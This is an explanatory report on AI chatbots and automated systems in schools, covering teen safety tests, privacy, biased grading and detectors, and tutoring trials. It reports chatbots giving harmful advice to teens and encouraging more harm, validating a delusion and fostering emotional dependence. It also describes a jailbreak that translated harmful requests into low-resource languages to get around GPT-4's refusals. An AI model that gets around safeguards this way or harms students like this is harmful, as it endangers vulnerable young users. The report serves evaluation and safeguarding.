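Common Sense Media (2025) tested four chatbots and found that they usually replied appropriately to a single, clear statement about mental health. In longer conversations, they missed hints and their safeguards weakened. OpenAI had acknowledged the same problem in ChatGPT in August 2025. A supplier that tests its tutor with one message at a time will therefore overestimate the tutor's safety.

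In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an unacceptable risk, based on more than 4,000 prompts that Common Sense Media's research arm tested before and after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than one in four cases that called for it. OpenAI said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

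Repeating the same prompts on the same kinds of account was a sensible way to find out what the launch had changed. But the testers chose the prompts, so the one-in-four figure does not measure how often ChatGPT fails actual teenagers. Products also differ a good deal. The institute rated Claude a moderate risk in March 2026. Education Week (2026) reported that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had earlier told a user who said they were hearing voices that the CIA was running "psychological ops" on their skull.

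Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, for the wrongful death of her 14-year-old son. The company agreed to settle in January 2026. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* mentions the case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide over several months. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Neither chatbot was a school product, but a student could similarly go from asking about homework to discussing a personal crisis with any AI tutor that accepts free text.

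### Dangerous and sexual material

Requests for dangerous material are usually easier to detect than distress, because the student has to describe what she wants. Developers train models to refuse these requests, and a content filter can block the reply if the model doesn't refuse. In 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and still got 638 harmful replies from ChatGPT, including advice on hiding drunkenness at school and a plan for a restrictive diet. In 47 per cent of those cases, the chatbot followed up by encouraging further harmful behaviour, according to Education Week (2025). The researchers were looking for failures, so their count does not measure how often students would get harmful replies by accident.

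Study products can fail in the same way. ArnoldIT's *AI and Kids* (2025), citing Forbes, reports that SchoolGPT, a chatbot from the study-app company KnowUnity, explained how to make a dangerous illegal drug.

An AI tutor in a school cannot simply refuse every mention of drugs or death, because health classes cover overdoses and English classes read *Romeo and Juliet*. A student who says her question is for a presentation is often telling the truth. The model has to infer her purpose from the conversation, and it will sometimes mistake a harmless purpose for a harmful one, or the reverse.

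Safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79 per cent of the requests, though it refused nearly all of them in English. Current models are much better at these languages, but a school whose students speak many languages should still ask which ones the supplier has tested.

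Photographs can also get past a filter that examines only text. For example, a student might ask only about algebra but attach a picture of her worksheet that also shows fresh injuries on her arm. The Department for Education expects filters to cover images, multiple languages, misspellings and abbreviations, and to remain effective throughout a conversation. These expectations appear in *Generative AI*, its safety standards for school products in England, which it updated in January 2026. The standards set goals for suppliers, but a school still needs test results to know whether a particular product meets them.

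Sexual conversation seems easier to prevent, at least where a developer tries. ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual roleplay in the institute's tests. Sexual images of real people are harder for a school to deal with because the person harmed may never have used the product. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 12 per cent of students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fabricated image or recording) of someone connected with their school. Students can make deepfakes with many tools, and a filter on the school's own tutor covers only that tool.

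### Companionship

The California School Boards Association's *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors* distinguishes companion chatbots, meant mainly for friendship or romance, from general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But a general assistant can gradually become a companion. For example, a student might thank it for explaining an equation, and it asks how her day went. The next evening it brings up her answer, and after a few weeks she is opening it even when she has no homework.

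No single message in that sequence would trigger a filter. Preventing such a sequence depends on the developer's training of the model, the supplier's system prompt, and whether the product stores personal details or ever ends a session. Under OpenAI's existing rules for users under 18, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, but the institute found that it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. The teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep users talking, but Bot Mutiny reports that it kept other invitations to stay.

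The English standards are stricter. Under them, suppliers should avoid phrases such as "I think" and use human names and avatars only in activities such as language role-play. Products should also have time limits that only staff can override. In her *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson argued that AI which mimics human social cues can lead children to trust it and confide in it more than is healthy. She was especially concerned about young children and those with special educational needs. In the American survey, half of the students with a formal disability support plan talked with AI at least weekly, compared with 30 per cent of other students, though these figures include conversations about schoolwork.

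A time limit would clearly cut short an evening of chat, but removing the word "I" from a program's replies might not stop a lonely student from confiding in it if the replies are always patient.

### Age checks and parental controls

A teen mode protects only students the product identifies as teenagers. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but in a survey of 1,211 young people, more than a third of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

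Because children can enter a false date of birth, OpenAI also estimates a user's age from signals such as conversation topics and the times of day the account is active. In the institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in study mode. But a student can leave study mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from her message, or stay in it and press "Show me the answer". Alerts to parents were also unreliable. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so a parent who receives none might reasonably but wrongly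 conclude that nothing has happened.

Schools know how old their students are, so school accounts avoid the problem of false birth dates, but somebody still has to decide which ages should have access. In August 2026, Google made Gemini available to school students of all ages (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*). The following month, New York City suspended student-facing AI tools in elementary and middle schools for a year, and Los Angeles announced restrictions for students of all ages (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*).

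### School products built on the same models

A school's AI tutor may use the same model as the chatbot on a student's phone. Screenwise's *Is MagicSchool AI actually for students or just teachers* (2026) describes MagicSchool, which now has chat rooms for students, as a wrapper around models such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. For ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI adds settings, prompts, filters and interface features to the accounts of users it believes to be teenagers, rather than using a separate model.

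If a model tends to miss hints of distress, a school product that uses it may have the same weakness unless the supplier compensates for it. The supplier can restrict topics, use stricter filters and alert the school's staff, so its product may be considerably safer than a consumer chatbot that uses the same model. It may also be less safe, if a long system prompt about teaching makes the model ignore everything else. A rating of ChatGPT therefore gives a school reason to ask questions about a tutor built on OpenAI's models, but does not show how safe that tutor is.

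Independent tests of school products are much scarcer than tests of consumer chatbots. Common Sense Media (2025) rated AI teaching assistants, including Khanmigo, MagicSchool and Google's, a moderate risk, but teachers use these tools, and a student in distress normally would not. When the English standards changed, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools already in schools would fall short, but this was informed opinion rather than a test result.

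Building a product for a sensitive purpose does not make it safe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, which were often no safer than general chatbots.

### Whether a tutor should refuse personal talk

Common Sense Media advises AI companies to fix the failings of their mental health support or disable it for teenagers. On that view, an AI tutor in a school should keep to schoolwork. A firm limit is easy to test, and it prevents the long conversations in which safeguards weaken.

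In Spill's *With teens comfortable confiding in AI, should schools embrace it*, a counsellor with about 360 middle school students values her school's chatbot for dealing with "small fires" such as breakups, which leaves her more time for students close to a crisis. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) reports a survey researcher's view that AI could help make up for a shortage of clinicians, provided its advice is sound. The therapy-app tests show that this condition is hard to meet.

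The English standards take a position between these two. A product should not draw students into personal conversation, but if a student shows signs of distress it should direct her to human help and, where necessary, alert the school's safeguarding lead. The signs include talk of suicide, phrases such as "no one will help" and sudden use at night. (EU law separately prohibits most software that infers students' emotions from their faces or voices.)

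The best policy for a particular student depends partly on what she would do otherwise. A sympathetic chatbot may delay her from talking to a counsellor, but if she would have told nobody, a refusal may end the only conversation she was willing to have. The English survey suggests that most adolescents who use chatbots for support have other help too, but the isolated ones matter most here, and an average provides little information about them.

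A tutor can also respond to a student's distress without becoming a counsellor. NPR quotes a 15-year-old who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would survive. A school tutor could tell him that one test rarely ruins an average, suggest that he talk to his teacher, and offer him a practice problem. Replying "I can only help with maths" would be bad for him and dangerous for a student who writes that she does not want to be alive. In her case, the tutor should stop the lesson, tell her plainly that this is serious, and give her a way to reach a person immediately.

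Under the English standards, replies to distress should be "non-validating". Suppliers will need to interpret this carefully. A tutor shouldn't agree with a student that nobody cares about her, but it can acknowledge that she is upset.

### What the records contain

An algebra tutor's developers decide in advance what it will record. A chatbot's records contain whatever the student writes.

| | Algebra tutor | Chatbot |
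|---|---|---|
| Possible entry | 3x = 25; step 2; 14 seconds; one hint | "cant focus, mums back in hospital and dad got a letter from immigration" |
| People it describes | The student | The student and both parents |
| What it reveals | What she finds hard and when she works | Her mother's health and her father's contact with immigration authorities |

The tutor's log could embarrass a student or influence a decision about her, since it records years of her errors. A school can delete the log's column of times without reading it, but it would have to search her chatbot conversations to find and delete facts about her parents. Her parents never used the chatbot and may not know that it holds anything about them. Voice recordings and photographs can also capture other people in the room.

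In a typical school product, the student's message goes first to the supplier's servers. The supplier sends it, along with any notes from earlier conversations, to the model's developer, sometimes through a cloud company. A separate filtering service may also receive a copy. Each company may keep its own log for a period that depends on its contract, so deleting the conversation from the student's screen may not delete the other copies.

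If she uses a personal ChatGPT account instead, her words go directly to OpenAI under terms that her school did not negotiate. OpenAI may use her words to train its models unless she or a parent turns this off. Deleting a log does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

### Limits on keeping and using it

The English standards tell suppliers not to use personal data for commercial purposes, including training, without a confirmed lawful basis. They also require suppliers to get permission before training a model on a student's essay, because the student normally owns the copyright. If the student is under 18, a parent or guardian must give that permission.

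In the United States, the American Federation of Teachers has written contract terms that school districts can add to their agreements with AI companies. The terms prohibit companion-style chatbots and training on data from students or teachers, and they require companies to report a data breach within 72 hours. If a company breaks the terms, districts can end the contract and seek damages. Keierleber reports that Microsoft accepted the terms in September 2026 and that Anthropic has since accepted them too. By December, about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding them to their contracts with Microsoft. A parent who campaigned for New York's moratorium called the terms "a giant nothingburger" because they do not address AI's effects on learning and wellbeing. The terms also do not protect students who use their own accounts on their own phones.

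Protecting students from harm can conflict with protecting their privacy. A product can detect that a student has started writing at two in the morning, or has hinted at despair in three separate sessions, only if it keeps records of earlier sessions. Under the English standards, suppliers should detect such patterns but also store as little as possible. A supplier could partly reconcile these aims by keeping a brief flag instead of the full text, but staff would then find it harder to tell a real warning from a joke.

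Students who depend on school equipment also have less privacy. In Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), Laird points out that only students who can afford their own devices can keep their messages away from school monitoring software. The chatbot's developer still receives messages sent from a personal device.

### When student data has got out

In 2024 a former executive of AllHere, which had built a chatbot called Ed for Los Angeles schools, alleged that the chatbot put students' personal information into prompts that did not need it. He also alleged that the company shared those prompts with other companies and processed them overseas. If he was right, the product itself was sending student data further than it should have, without any hacking.

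In the largest known theft of school records, a hacker used stolen login details in December 2024 to enter the systems of PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for thousands of North American schools. The theft did not involve a chatbot. Federal prosecutors said the hacker obtained data on more than 60 million students, in some cases including Social Security numbers and medical information. A 19-year-old college student pleaded guilty the following year.

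Smaller breaches seem to be common. Laird and colleagues found that 23 per cent of American teachers reported a large-scale data breach at their school in 2024–25, including 28 per cent of those who used AI for many school purposes and 18 per cent of those who used it for few or none. Schools that use more AI may also use more software of every kind, so this difference does not show that AI caused the breaches. But adding a chatbot creates another set of records that could be stolen, and nobody can predict what those records will reveal in the way they could with a list of names and grades.

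## Grading, prediction and unequal treatment

Schools also make decisions about students using software that predicts who will drop out, marks essays, flags suspicious behaviour in exams and estimates whether a chatbot wrote their homework. Most of these programs are task-specific, and several have made more mistakes about some groups of students than about others. Task-specific systems are therefore not necessarily fair, although their errors are easier to count than a chatbot's.

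### A dropout predictor in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System. It calculated a risk score for every public school student in grades 6 to 9 from more than 40 pieces of information, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). These included test scores, attendance, disciplinary history and family income. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported that they also included race. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students, each labeled green, yellow or red.

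When the system predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Students who had founded their school's first Black Student Union described in The Markup (2023) why the labels hurt. In its own 2021 analysis, the department had found that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students.

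The department gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. A false alarm might do little harm if it only leads a teacher to give the student extra help, but a teacher who sees a red label may instead expect less of her. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied almost a decade of the state's data and found that the system ranked students by risk accurately, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation.

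*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout predictors reproduce injustice however accurate they are, because they stigmatise the students they label. This criticism is fair when a system labels students without ensuring that they get help, but it seems too strong when the alerts reliably lead to tutoring.

### Comparing error rates by group

Once students have finished school, an auditor can count a dropout predictor's mistakes separately for each group. The figures below are invented.

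| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Did not graduate on time | 100 | 200 |
| – of whom the system flagged | 60 | 160 |
| Graduated on time | 900 | 800 |
| – of whom the system flagged | 90 | 240 |
| False-positive rate (flagged graduates ÷ all graduates) | 10% | 30% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 60% | 60% |

The supplier could truthfully say that alarms are equally reliable for both groups, since 60 per cent are false in each, but among students who will graduate, those in group B are three times as likely to get a red label as those in group A. Three quantities determine the false-positive rate: the share of the group that does not graduate (p), the share of alarms that are false (f), and the share of non-graduates the system catches (c).

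False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × f/(1 − f) × c

For group B, this is 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 0.30. If the state required a false-positive rate of 10 per cent for both groups while keeping the share of alarms that are false at 60 per cent, the system could identify only 27 per cent of group B's non-graduates, compared with 60 per cent of group A's. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect predictor cannot equalise all these rates when the groups' outcomes differ. Somebody has to choose which inequality matters most, and a table like this shows them the trade-off.

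The audit can overstate false alarms because it includes flagged students who graduated thanks to help they received. Wisconsin did not record that help, so nobody can separate these cases from real mistakes, though Perdomo's results suggest there were few such students.

### Proctoring and essay scoring

Proctoring software uses a webcam to flag students who look away, leave the frame or behave unusually during an online exam. Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues at the University of Louisville reported in 2022 that, in a sample of 357 students, one such program flagged those with darker skin more often than others, and women with the darkest skin most often. Proctoring is harder to audit than dropout prediction because a school seldom learns who cheated. Researchers at the University of Twente asked six of 30 volunteers to cheat so that they would know, and the program they tested, Proctorio,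 flagged none of the six.

Automated essay scorers are much older than chatbots, and their developers usually train them on thousands of essays that people have marked. In 2012, ETS, the company behind the TOEFL English test and the GRE graduate admissions test, compared its e-rater program with human markers. The scores were similar for most groups, with some exceptions. For example, test-takers from mainland China got higher scores from the program than from people. ETS could set rules for when a human mark should override the program's because it knew which groups were affected and by how much.

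These older scorers can still mark better than a language model. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found that their scores agreed more closely with human markers' scores than a language model's did.

### When a general-purpose model marks the work

A teacher can now paste an essay into a chatbot and ask for a mark, a use that EU law treats as high-risk. The mark depends on the prompt, which each teacher writes differently, and on anything else in the conversation. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on the student's stated race, social class and type of school. The order in which she gave it the descriptions also affected the scores. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), changing "White" to "Black" in the prompt lowered ChatGPT's score for a third-grader's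 essay, though one example cannot establish how often this happens.

Researchers usually judge a model's marks by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human markers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. High agreement does not rule out bias. If a model matches the human mark for nine students in ten and gives the tenth one point less, its kappa could be excellent even if the tenth student is always a second-language writer. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) therefore also reports the average signed difference from human marks, which an auditor can calculate separately for each group.

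In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested how much writing style affects grades when the content stays the same. They wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote every answer with grammar errors, in informal English and in non-native phrasing. Two open models, explicitly told to ignore style, marked every version out of 10. The rewritten essays lost the following number of points on average.

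| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Llama's deduction for informal language was also very consistent. Its mean was 4.25 times its standard deviation, so almost every essay lost about two points. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, so a student who writes "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" in an algebra answer can apparently expect a fair mark.

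The experiment probably overstates the unfairness somewhat, because it is hard to turn an argument into slang without weakening it. Human markers gave one score per question and did not mark the rewritten versions, so they might have marked those down too. The models' marks correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.32 and 0.34), partly because the human scores all fell between 7 and 10. Both models are now old. Still, the results show that telling a model to ignore style is not enough to make it do so, and a school should test that instruction before relying on it.

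Dialect can have a similar effect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same sentences in African American Vernacular English and in Standard American English. All 19 rated the African American Vernacular English version less professional, and on average they rated it less likely to come from an educated speaker. The study did not test grading, but the same association could easily affect a model's marks for "clarity" or "voice".

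Bias in model grading does not always disadvantage the group one would expect. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a version of GPT-3.5 marked 880 TOEFL essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model was more lenient than human markers with all four groups, especially the German speakers. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native writers when the model had correctly inferred their first language from the essay. Differences by gender were minimal. Removing names from essays would therefore not be enough to prevent unequal marking.

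Models can also overrate students. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models judged described students with how they judged "a student" of no stated group. When asked about places in gifted programmes, the models rated African American boys 0.56 points higher than the student of no stated group. Research on human counsellors has mostly found the opposite bias. A supplier that assumed its model shared human prejudices and corrected for them could make this error worse.

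### Bias in feedback

Written feedback can be unfair even when the mark is fair. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. For each essay, they changed only a sentence describing the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". They then compared how often words appeared in the comments across these descriptions.

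When the prompt described the student as an English language learner, the models wrote more about spelling and verb tenses and less about evidence and reasoning. For the same essays, Hispanic students also got more corrections of their English than White students. Comments to Black students contained more praise and more references to personal experience, and comments to girls contained more words such as "love" and "empathy". Students described as high achievers got suggestions for developing their ideas, while low achievers got lists of errors. These differences were in the written comments, so an audit of scores alone would have missed them.

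Some of these adjustments may be good teaching. The prompt called for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", so encouraging a student described as unmotivated seems reasonable. But being Hispanic is not a learning need, and extra grammar corrections for Hispanic students leave less room for comments on the argument.

Tan and colleagues also measured the size of the shifts by calculating what share of the comments consisted of the 20 words most typical of feedback to each group. For English language learners the share rose from 4.9 to 8.7 per cent, and for Black students from 1.0 to 2.9 per cent. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had chosen words that were more common in that feedback, so the words themselves are better evidence than the percentages. When the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. Nobody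 measured whether the comments changed how well students wrote afterwards.

### Behaviour plans that differ by name

American schools write behaviour intervention plans for students who are repeatedly disruptive or aggressive, and several AI teacher assistants can draft them. In 2025, Common Sense Media tested the tools from MagicSchool and Google with a single description of a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media's researchers ran the prompt 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students. Each set was split evenly between girls' and boys' names.

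The plans for students with Black-coded names were more punitive overall. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression along with positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, and Kareem's plan did not mention positive reinforcement. A teacher would probably find any one of these plans reasonable. The pattern was visible only across the whole set, and a teacher normally asks for one plan at a time.

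Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the result. This is a weaker defence than it would be for a dropout predictor, because a model's replies vary and the companies may have changed the model or prompt since the test. The researchers' case would also be stronger if they published an effect size, ideally based on ratings by people who could not see the names. Google switched off the shortcut that offered these plans while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it tells teachers not to enter students' names. Following that advice would remove the cue used in this experiment, but not cues in a description of the student's background.

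In its *AI Teacher Assistants* assessment, Common Sense Media advises teachers not to use AI to write behaviour plans, progress reports or the individual education plans of students with disabilities. It reasons that these documents draw on many sources over a long period, whereas the tool works from only a short description. This would be a good reason for caution even if the plans showed no racial bias.

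### Detectors of AI-written text

The spread of chatbots has given schools a new task-specific system to worry about, the AI-text detector. It estimates the likelihood that a model wrote a passage, and a teacher may treat a high score as evidence of cheating. In 2023, Stanford researchers ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native writers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the essays as AI-written.

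Many AI-text detectors rely on how predictable a text is. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that even detectors trained on labelled examples largely measure how typical the writing is. Students still learning English tend to use common words and set phrases, so their honest work can look like a model's.

Newer research shows that false-positive rates depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts written before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They also tested the same manuscripts after a professional editor had improved the English. Editing cut one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent and raised another's from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. Paying for help with her English could therefore make a student more or less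 likely to be wrongly flagged, depending on which detector her university uses.

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most detectors flagged essays by English language learners more often than those by other students, but the effect was usually small, and the more accurate detectors tended to be less biased. Seven detectors flagged significantly more essays by non-White English learners, while only one did so for White English learners. Sample size may partly explain this contrast, since the same difference is easier to detect in a larger group, and the study had 9,443 essays by non-White English learners but only 1,221 by White English learners.

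The best commercial detectors now do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, half of them from admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8 per cent of the earlier applicants, and Pangram from 0.3 per cent. The study found no sign that international applicants or those who had taken an English test were wrongly flagged more often. However, these applicants were strong writers by school standards.

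Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three AI-text detectors on 495 passages by professional writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6 per cent. The detectors also missed 10 to 18 per cent of AI passages when the model was given five samples of an author's work and imitated the style. A student who gives a chatbot her old essays is therefore more likely to escape detection than one who simply asks for an essay.

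GPTZero says its latest version flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the Stanford study. That is encouraging, but the essays have been public for years, and any company would make sure its detector passed a test on them. GPTZero's report of no false positives among 10,402 American school essays is more informative.

A school can choose a detector's error rate, within limits, by changing the score needed for a flag. A higher score reduces false accusations but lets more AI writing through. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that institutions first decide what false-positive rate they can accept and then look for a detector that meets it. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy. Even at that rate, if 1,000 honest students each submit 20 essays a year, 100 essays will be falsely flagged.

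A student's risk of being accused also depends on more than a detector's error rate. Education Week reported that in a 2024 Common Sense Media survey, 20 per cent of Black teenagers and 7 per cent of White teenagers said someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated. Yet most detectors in Stowe's study were less likely to flag essays by Black students. Schools may use different detectors from those in the study, and the survey relied on students' own accounts. Teachers may also be quicker to suspect Black students and check their work.

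### Whether human markers do better

Supporters of automated marking can reasonably reply that human markers disagree with one another and have their own prejudices. David Quinn tested for prejudice in 2020 by asking 1,549 American teachers to assess a second-grader's writing, with the writer's brother named either Dashawn or Connor. Teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level. When they used a rubric with specific criteria, the difference disappeared.

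Few studies of AI marking can show whether AI or teachers mark more fairly, because most treat human marks as the correct answer. If teachers undervalue a group's essays by half a point and a model does the same, the model's measured bias is zero. Liu, Qi and Lu's study and the ETS comparison show where machine and human marks differ, but not which are right. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, too, overpraise minority students and withhold criticism from them, but tested only models. The experiment on behaviour plans also had no human comparison.

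Stowe and colleagues asked three expert annotators to identify AI-written texts. Their accuracy was between 45 and 53 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Their errors did not differ significantly by student group, but each annotator saw as few as 25 human-written texts from some groups, so a sizeable bias could have gone unnoticed. For example, one annotator's error rates differed by 18 percentage points between richer and poorer students, but this difference was not statistically significant.

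The admissions staff in Isley's study were better at spotting AI writing, at least if GPTZero's verdicts were correct. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 per cent of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, by about 0.11 points on a six-point scale for each step up in suspicion, after the researchers adjusted for the essay's quality and whether AI had written it. An applicant whose essay sounds like AI writing could therefore lose marks without anyone accusing her of using AI.

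A fairer comparison would give teachers and models the same essays with the names and dialects changed, as Quinn did with teachers alone. A school district could easily run a thousand altered essays through a model overnight and repeat the test after every update. Teachers are much harder to test this way, but a biased teacher marks perhaps a hundred students a year, while a biased model may mark students in every school that uses it.

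## What trials with students have found

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one of the longest trials of an AI tutor in ordinary schools. The trial tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years from autumn 2024. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's practice exercises, with Khanmigo available in a chat window. Khanmigo withheld answers and replied with hints and questions about the exercise on the screen.

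The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which also used software in 14 of the 18 schools. The most common program was Waggle, which adapts its practice problems to the student but cannot hold a conversation.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others on the district's standardised mathematics test. In the first year the difference was only 0.02 SD, which could easily have been chance. In the second year, when students practised more, it was 0.08 SD. The two-year average falls just short of statistical significance, but the main measure, a gain of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, is significant.

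In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger figure from the same paper, 0.14 SD, which is the estimated effect of attending the sessions for the whole second year. Many students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved, and the estimate scales up the average gain to allow for them. It assumes that students who left got no further benefit from their earlier practice, and if that is wrong, 0.14 SD is too high. The smaller figure is more useful to a district that wants to know the average gain across all the students it enrols. Even the smaller gain may be good value, because the software cost about $15 per student per year.

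### How much the AI contributed

The gains look similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Students in the trial gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study by Taryn Eames and colleagues, which used the same website and test but not Khanmigo, found gains per hour of 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classes that used their time best.

Students seldom asked Khanmigo for help. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year with records of their exercises. Of these students, 96 per cent wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all the messages, 39 per cent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. In January 2026 Khan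 Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students were no more likely than before to use it after a mistake.

We can therefore learn little from the trial about how Khanmigo would affect a student who used it often. Students who mastered more skills gained more on the test. After the researchers adjusted for skills mastered, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not gain more. But nobody assigned students to chat more or less, so this comparison is only suggestive. The test may also overstate the programme's benefits, because Khan Academy uses the scores to choose each student's exercises. The researchers plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which isn't used to choose exercises.

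The sessions did at least get students to practise for about 30 minutes a week. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a trial of another AI tutoring platform in which after-school students averaged two minutes a week on their own and three with a human tutor, which is too little time for any tutor to teach much.

### Trials against no extra teaching

The size of a gain depends partly on what the control group was doing. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, finds substantial gains in all four of the trials she reviews. But the control group had no extra lessons in a trial in Nigeria, and a carefully designed class in one at Harvard. A tutor that helps students more than no extra lessons might still help them less than a carefully designed class.

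*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, evaluated an after-school English programme at nine schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks in 2024, students aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. They worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept them on task. The researchers randomly selected participants from the students who had asked to join, and the rest had only their ordinary lessons.

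Students who won a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English. The usually quoted figure, 0.31 SD, is for the whole test, which also covered AI and computers. These students also scored 0.21 SD higher on their schools' own English exam, which covered the full year's work, so they seem to have learned more than the topics they practised.

The programme gave participating students up to 18 hours of supervised English practice that the control group did not get. Eighteen hours with a teacher and a textbook might also have raised scores, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from Copilot. This may not matter much to a school with no teacher to spare, but a school choosing between Copilot and another use of the 18 hours would need a trial that compares the two.

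Half of the control group and 36 per cent of those offered a place also missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far this imbalance could have distorted the results, and the gain remained positive. However, when they left out one large school, the overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the study's code and reproduced every table and figure, which confirms the calculations but doesn't show how the absent students would have scored.

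In a trial in Ghana by Owen Henkel and colleagues, students who spent an hour a week with a mathematics tutor on a phone gained 0.36 standard deviations more than students without access to it.

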